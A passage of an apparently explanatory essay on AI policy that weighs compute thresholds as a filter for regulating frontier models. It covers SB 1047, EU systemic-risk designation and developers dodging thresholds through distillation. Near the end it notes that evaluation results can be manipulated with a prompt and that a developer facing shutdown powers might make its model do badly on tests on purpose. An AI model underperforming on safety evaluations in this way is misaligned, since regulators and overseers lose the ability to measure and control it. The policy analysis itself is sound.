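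Early versions of SB 1047 would have covered models below the compute threshold if their abilities were similar to those of models above it. The EU considers benchmark results when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. No law yet applies to a model automatically because of its test score.

### A filter that is only costly to evade

Heim and Koessler answer most of these difficulties by arguing that a first filter only has to put developers who evade it at a disadvantage. A developer that trains with much less compute gets a less capable model. In the example, each tenfold cut in compute costs the developer $200 million. The other targets are cheaper to fake, since a company can change an internal price with a memo or a test result with a prompt.

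Substitutes for compute reduce what a developer loses by staying under the threshold. One study of language models found that distilling from an older model gave the same ability with 60 percent less compute. Suppose a developer can do this but would not have bothered without the law. If it had planned a run of up to 2.5 times the threshold, it can stay under without losing ability. If it had planned up to 4.4 times, it still gains by staying under. The threshold still catches a developer planning a run ten times its size.

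Their reply also depends on what happens to a model that the filter catches. If the duties cost $200 million instead of $50 million, every developer planning a run of up to ten times the threshold would gain by staying below it, even without distillation. At $400 million, the same would be true for runs of up to 100 times the threshold. California's proposed shutdown powers could raise the expected cost to that level for a company with one main product. If crossing the threshold led only to testing, as both Heim and Koessler and Transformer recommend, developers would have little reason to stay below it. But a developer afraid of a shutdown order would then have a strong reason to make its model do badly on the tests.
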